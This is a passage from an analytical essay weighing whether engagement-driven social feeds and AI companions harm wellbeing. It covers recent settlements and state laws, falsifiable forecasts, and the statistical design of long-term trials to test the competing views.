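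New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict what they call "addictive feeds" for minors. Unless a parent agrees, platforms may not use a child's past behaviour to rank the posts the child sees, with some exceptions such as posts from accounts the child follows. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

These laws regulate the ranking itself, which the Meta settlement mostly doesn't. But they restrict personalisation whatever reward the system is trained on. A recommender that had learned a girl loves bicycle repair, and stopped when she had seen enough, would need her parents' consent just as a personalised feed of prank clips would.

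In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked, on free-speech grounds, the part that hid like counts by default. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to hide those counts from minors in most of the country. Companies can therefore agree in settlements to rules that a legislature might not be allowed to impose.

Rules for AI companions are more modest. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Public Citizen puts average use of Character.AI at 93 minutes a day, which is too little to trigger the reminder. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators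 removed it. New York's law has similar rules on suicide and requires regular reminders for adults as well.

Character.AI went further than either law in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then, families had sued it over teenagers' suicides.

### Who counts this as success

James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, sees the Meta agreement as proof that the threat of large payments works. In the group's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), he attributes the agreement to evidence from the trial and to pending legislation in California. Optimists who rely on institutions to correct these systems can point out that the states won enforceable limits within three years of suing, a much shorter wait than smokers had.

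Florida's attorney general calls the settlement payouts "peanuts" and wants a trial, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. Pessimists can add that Meta's researchers recommended private accounts five years before every teenager got one, and that the settlement restores for minors a ban on cosmetic filters that Zuckerberg had lifted.

This record supports the optimists who expect society to adapt, but it is a difficulty for those who expect market incentives to be enough. Meta's interest in keeping customers for years did not lead it to protect them without a lawsuit from 47 states. The market optimists can reply that Facebook and YouTube voluntarily accepted some loss of usage when they changed their rankings, and that a record of lawsuits leaves out changes made without a dispute. It is also hard to tell whether a decision is voluntary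 when a company makes it with a trial approaching.

Companies usually concede limits for minors first, because parents can demand them for a child without telling other adults how to live. The Meta settlement sets no default limit for adults, even those who want to stop scrolling at midnight, and adults who set their own limit can switch it off without anyone else's approval.

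## What would count as a test between the two views

Meta limited teenagers' use after 47 states sued it, and both sides can cite that as support. The optimists' position contains three claims that are easy to confuse. They say that engineers can build a feed or chatbot that leaves people better off than one trained on engagement. Some add that this will happen without a law or a lawsuit to force it. And they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm to people who become dependent or isolated.

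The same result can support one of these claims and count against another. Suppose a platform tries a feed trained on users' considered judgments, finds that users are happier after a year, and drops the feed because they watched 7% less. Redirection would then be possible, but the platform would not be doing it voluntarily. Harris, who blames the business model, could have predicted both the happier users and the platform's decision. A pessimist who thinks the damage comes from seeing other people's lives, however a feed ranks them, would have to explain why users became happier.

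### Forecasts that could fail

The prediction "Feeds will isolate us" can't be proven wrong because it has no amount or date. The forecasts below have both, but they are illustrations that nobody on either side has endorsed.

| Claim | Population | Forecast | By the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists: it is possible | Adults on a platform with at least 100 million users | A year on a feed trained on considered judgments raises life satisfaction by at least 0.05 SD, compared with the usual feed | 2029 |
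| Optimists: it will happen unforced | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X | At least two make such a feed the default for adults where no law requires it, and keep it for a year although viewing falls | 2030 |
| Optimists: it will outweigh the harm | American adults on Facebook | Leaving for six weeks improves mood by less than 0.02 SD, down from 0.06 in 2020 | 2030 |
| Pessimists: more compulsion | American adults with smartphones | Self-control problems cause at least 40% of the use of social apps and chatbots, compared with 31% for social apps and browsers in 2020 | 2030 |
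| Pessimists: more isolation | Adults signing up for an AI companion | After a year, they see friends or family on at least a tenth fewer days than similar people without one | 2030 |

The thresholds are a matter of judgment. An effect of 0.05 SD is close to what people gained by leaving Facebook. If a redirected feed helped its users much less than that, the case for redirection would be weak.

Regret would be easier to track. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never been created, compared with 34% for Instagram and 15% for YouTube. If feeds are getting better for people, these shares should fall when pollsters ask the same question in 2030. But YouTube also has autoplay and a personalised feed, so regret must depend on more than how a platform ranks its videos, and it may also change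 with news coverage.

### Why national trends decide so little

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if pessimists are right ÷ chance if optimists are right)

If the American marriage rate falls for another five years, that won't favour either view if both considered the fall equally likely. Suppose pessimists had put the chance at 80% because of screens, and optimists had also put it at 80% because housing is expensive and people marry later. Someone who gave each view a 50% chance of being right before the fall should still do so afterwards (all these chances are invented).

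Suppose the two views start at even odds, and a trial produces a result that had a 60% chance under the pessimists' view and a 20% chance under the optimists'. The result is three times as likely under the pessimists' view, so the odds become 3 to 1 in its favour, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the trial had not produced that result, the odds would have been 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability of the pessimists' view would have fallen to 33%.

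A fall in time spent with friends, like a fall in marriage, is a weak test between the two views. Cowen expects people to adjust after a difficult start, so even a bad decade is consistent with his view.

The same evidence can fit both views, as Tyler Cowen and Jonathan Haidt found when they discussed the pandemic on Conversations with Tyler. Cowen said that closing schools had barely changed young people's wellbeing, which suggested to him that meeting face to face matters less than Haidt believes. Haidt replied that teenagers had already stopped seeing much of each other by 2019. He added that American schools make many children unhappy, so time away from school could have helped some of them while others sat alone in their rooms. Haidt then proposed comparing children who were stuck alone with children who had siblings or friends nearby, a test that could have counted against his view.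 He bet that the isolated children had got worse.

A result three times as likely under one view as under the other would move an undecided person from 50% to 75% confidence in that view, and a second, independent result of the same strength would move them to 90%. The results aren't independent if both trials share a flaw, such as volunteers who expected to feel better. The calculation also considers only these two views. If feeds hardly affect wellbeing, both views are wrong, and a figure of 75% for the pessimists' view shows only how likely it is relative to the optimists' view.

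How sure a government should be before it acts is a separate question. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, under which "probably unsafe" is enough. They reason that a needless age limit would make children wait a few years, whereas without a needed one they could lose their mental health. By that reasoning, being 75% sure is more than enough. Someone who thinks teenagers gain a lot online would want to be surer.

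### A year with a different reward

The most direct test would randomly assign users to feeds that draw on the same posts but are optimised for different rewards, and keep them there for at least a year. Researchers would measure life satisfaction, loneliness, failed attempts to cut down on use, and time spent with people offline.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to such a test, but it lasted six months, ran only on computers and used rankings that weren't aimed at wellbeing. Stray and colleagues report that industry experience suggests users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Friendships probably take longer to adjust. The feed can also keep changing, as may have happened after the sleep-reminder campaign, so researchers would have to track what it showed people as well as how they felt.

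Companies can already run long-term holdout experiments. Moehring and colleagues report that Meta has kept some users without adverts for years, and that Twitter kept some without a personalised feed. The researchers want to make holdout experiments compulsory. Each year, a company would freeze its platform's design for a random group of users, apart from fixes for immediate dangers such as content that encourages suicide. It would then publish how many people in each group still used the platform daily after one, six and 12 months, along with survey answers and measures of harm or wellbeing.

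Comparing the current feed with one frozen a year ago would show whether the company's own changes over that year had left users better off. That would help show whether companies improve their feeds without being forced to. It wouldn't show whether a different reward would work better, since both feeds might maximise engagement. Testing that would require giving some users a feed that maximises something else.

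The comparison feed also needs monitoring. Moehring and colleagues warn that if a company stops retraining the models behind the frozen version, that version will become outdated and make the current one look better by comparison. They want an independent auditor to check both. A control group's feed can also be better than usual. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual ranking around the 2020 election. Researchers testing a chronological feed at the time may therefore have compared it with a cleaner version of Facebook than people normally get.

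The number of people needed depends on d, the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,280 people in each group. Detecting one half that size, 0.025 SD, takes four times as many, about 25,100.

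Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for how each person felt at the start. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number required falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), from 6,280 per group to about 3,200. But they must recruit more to allow for dropout. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 answers to their sign-up survey and 3,739 to their final one, or 22%. At that rate, a team that didn't make the adjustment would have to start with about 28,000 people per group to finish with 6,280. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between the people who left and the people who stayed, which is reassuring, but they couldn't compare the two groups' final moods because the people who left didn't report theirs.

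### Whole schools and groups of friends

Changing one person's feed doesn't change her friends' feeds or give creators a reason to make different posts. Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate these wider effects, which they expect would have strengthened their results. A trial of individuals would also miss much of the collective harm that Haidt describes.

Researchers could assign whole schools instead, but pupils at one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 pupils from 100 schools. The intraclass correlation measures this likeness, as the share of the variation in wellbeing that lies between schools. The sample has to grow by a factor of:

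1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same school, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The trial then needs about 18,700 pupils, or 187 schools, in each arm. Groups of five friends would need fewer people. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is only 1.4, which gives about 8,800 people in each arm. But their other friends would still be on the app.

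A school trial could also vary how many pupils are paid to leave TikTok. Researchers might pay nobody in some schools, a randomly chosen fifth of pupils in others, and four-fifths in the rest, then compare the unpaid pupils across the three groups. If unpaid pupils become happier in schools where most others have left, then other people's use was harming them. If they become lonelier, a mass departure does harm that Haidt's argument leaves out.

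### A year with a companion

The companion trials so far have lasted from a single session to six weeks. In a longer trial, researchers could measure people's social contact as well as their comfort by asking them at random times how lonely they feel and having them record whom they saw.

Americans socialise on about 30% of days. To detect a fall to 27%, a trial needs roughly 3,550 people in each group if everyone fills in a diary for one day. But the people given the product also have to use it. After the three-week Replika trial, only 22% of those given it kept using it. If only 22% of the people given a companion in a year-long trial used it, the difference between the groups would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.66, and the trial would need more than 70,000 people per group.

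It would make more sense to recruit people who are already signing up for a companion and pay a random half to wait a year. The people signing up are also the ones pessimists worry about. At the end, researchers could ask the users to stop for a month. Some would want to stop and fail, and counting them would measure compulsive use directly. Researchers couldn't ethically run such a trial on children or people at risk of suicide, the groups at the centre of the lawsuits.

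Researchers should report results separately for people who began with friends and people who had none. Bloom's argument implies relief for those with nobody to talk to, and the pessimists' argument implies lost contact for everyone else, so an average across the two groups could hide both effects.

### Before and after a design change

When randomising isn't possible, researchers can compare places that change a design with places that don't, as they did when Facebook reached American colleges. The Meta settlement may allow such a comparison if teenagers in the three states that didn't join it keep the old version. Australia's age limit would allow one if more children complied.

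With only three states, a new school rule in one of them could produce the whole difference. It helps to look at people the change shouldn't affect. If 19-year-olds improve as much as 15-year-olds after a limit for under-18s, something other than the limit is probably responsible.

### How to read the results

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| A different reward raises life satisfaction by 0.05 SD over a year, and the company keeps it voluntarily | Optimists, including those who trust the market |
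| The same gain, but the company drops the feed because viewing falls | Optimists on what is possible, pessimists on incentives |
| The same gain, but companies adopt the feed only where a law requires it | Optimists who rely on institutions |
| A trial rules out any difference above 0.02 SD between rewards | Neither, because the reward matters less than both suppose |
| Pupils who stay on an app feel better when most of their school leaves | Pessimists, and Haidt in particular |
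| After a year, companion users are less lonely and see people as often as similar non-users | Optimists |
| After a year, companion users are less lonely but see people less | Optimists on comfort, pessimists on displacement |
| Marriage or time with friends falls nationally | Neither |

Ruling out a difference above 0.02 SD takes about 19,200 people per group, even if the measured difference is exactly zero.

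The claim that the good will outweigh the harm also needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Suppose a new feed raises life satisfaction by 0.06 SD for 95% of users and lowers it by 0.8 SD for the other 5%. The average rises by 0.017 SD, but someone who cares most about the worst-off would still reject the feed, even if a larger sample confirmed these figures.

### Fixing the question and getting the data

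Platforms may run tens of thousands of experiments a year, so a company could easily find a flattering one to publish. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers publicly record, before the trial, which outcomes they will measure, on whom, for how long, and how they will analyse the data.

The two sides should also record what size of effect would matter. Haidt told Cowen that he and his critics now agree that the correlation between social media use and poor mental health is 0.10 to 0.15 for boys and girls together, but still disagree about whether that is worth worrying about. If both sides had to name a threshold before seeing the data, at least one of them might have to give up part of its position.

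Researchers also need data that companies hold, and Moehring and colleagues note that several platforms have cut back access. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, lets researchers request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks including harm to mental wellbeing. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data safe. A national regulator vets them and passes the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 list the results of companies' own experiments among the data researchers may request.

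In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is a simpler obligation.

The law lets researchers examine tests a company has already run, but not require it to run new ones. Platform logs also don't record whether a user saw family last week, so researchers still need people who will answer surveys and let them link the answers to the logs. Character.AI, with 28 million users worldwide, is too small to fall under the data-access rule, and a year-long trial of its companions would depend on the company's cooperation.

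### Forecasts and bets already made

Experts have made forecasts on a related question, the use of AI for companionship. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and unusually accurate forecasters. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' forecast for American adults as 10% by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public expected 20% by 2040.

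Both sides could accept these forecasts, because they are only about use. Bloom would want to know whether the 30% had anyone else to talk to. Whether the forecasts come true also depends on how use is defined. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) finds that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, but that includes people who ask it for advice or use it for amusement, and who may not do so daily. By that definition, the forecast for 2040 has almost come true.

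Loose wording can make it impossible to tell whether a forecast was right. In *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 83 people predicted how many customers the most popular romantic companion would have before 2025. Their median was 5.84 million, but the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous". A better question would make clear whether a customer is someone who pays, has an account or used the app that month, and which source's count would be used.

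Forecasts of happiness have the opposite problem, because the measure is clear but hardly changes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey of the same expert panel in June and July 2026. Most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had shifted it much. Average life satisfaction is therefore unlikely to show the effect of a change in TikTok's ranking.

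The panel also expected chatbot users to want an average of about $450 to go without AI for a month. As with the $100 that people wanted for leaving Facebook, a high price could mean that the product is very useful or that it is very hard to give up.

Education Next's *Five Friendly Bets on Teen Life in 2036* includes a wager on teenagers' screen time, as reported by parents of 13- to 17-year-olds. Both bettors expect it to fall and disagree only about how far. Their reasons include the campaign led by Haidt and others, and the possibility that AI devices without screens will take over some of what phones do now. If that happens, teenagers could spend as long with machines as before.

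Cowen's forecast about screen time has the same gap. A girl who talked to a chatbot through earbuds all evening would add no screen time, so she would count in his favour. A bet on how many days a week teenagers see a friend in person would avoid this problem.
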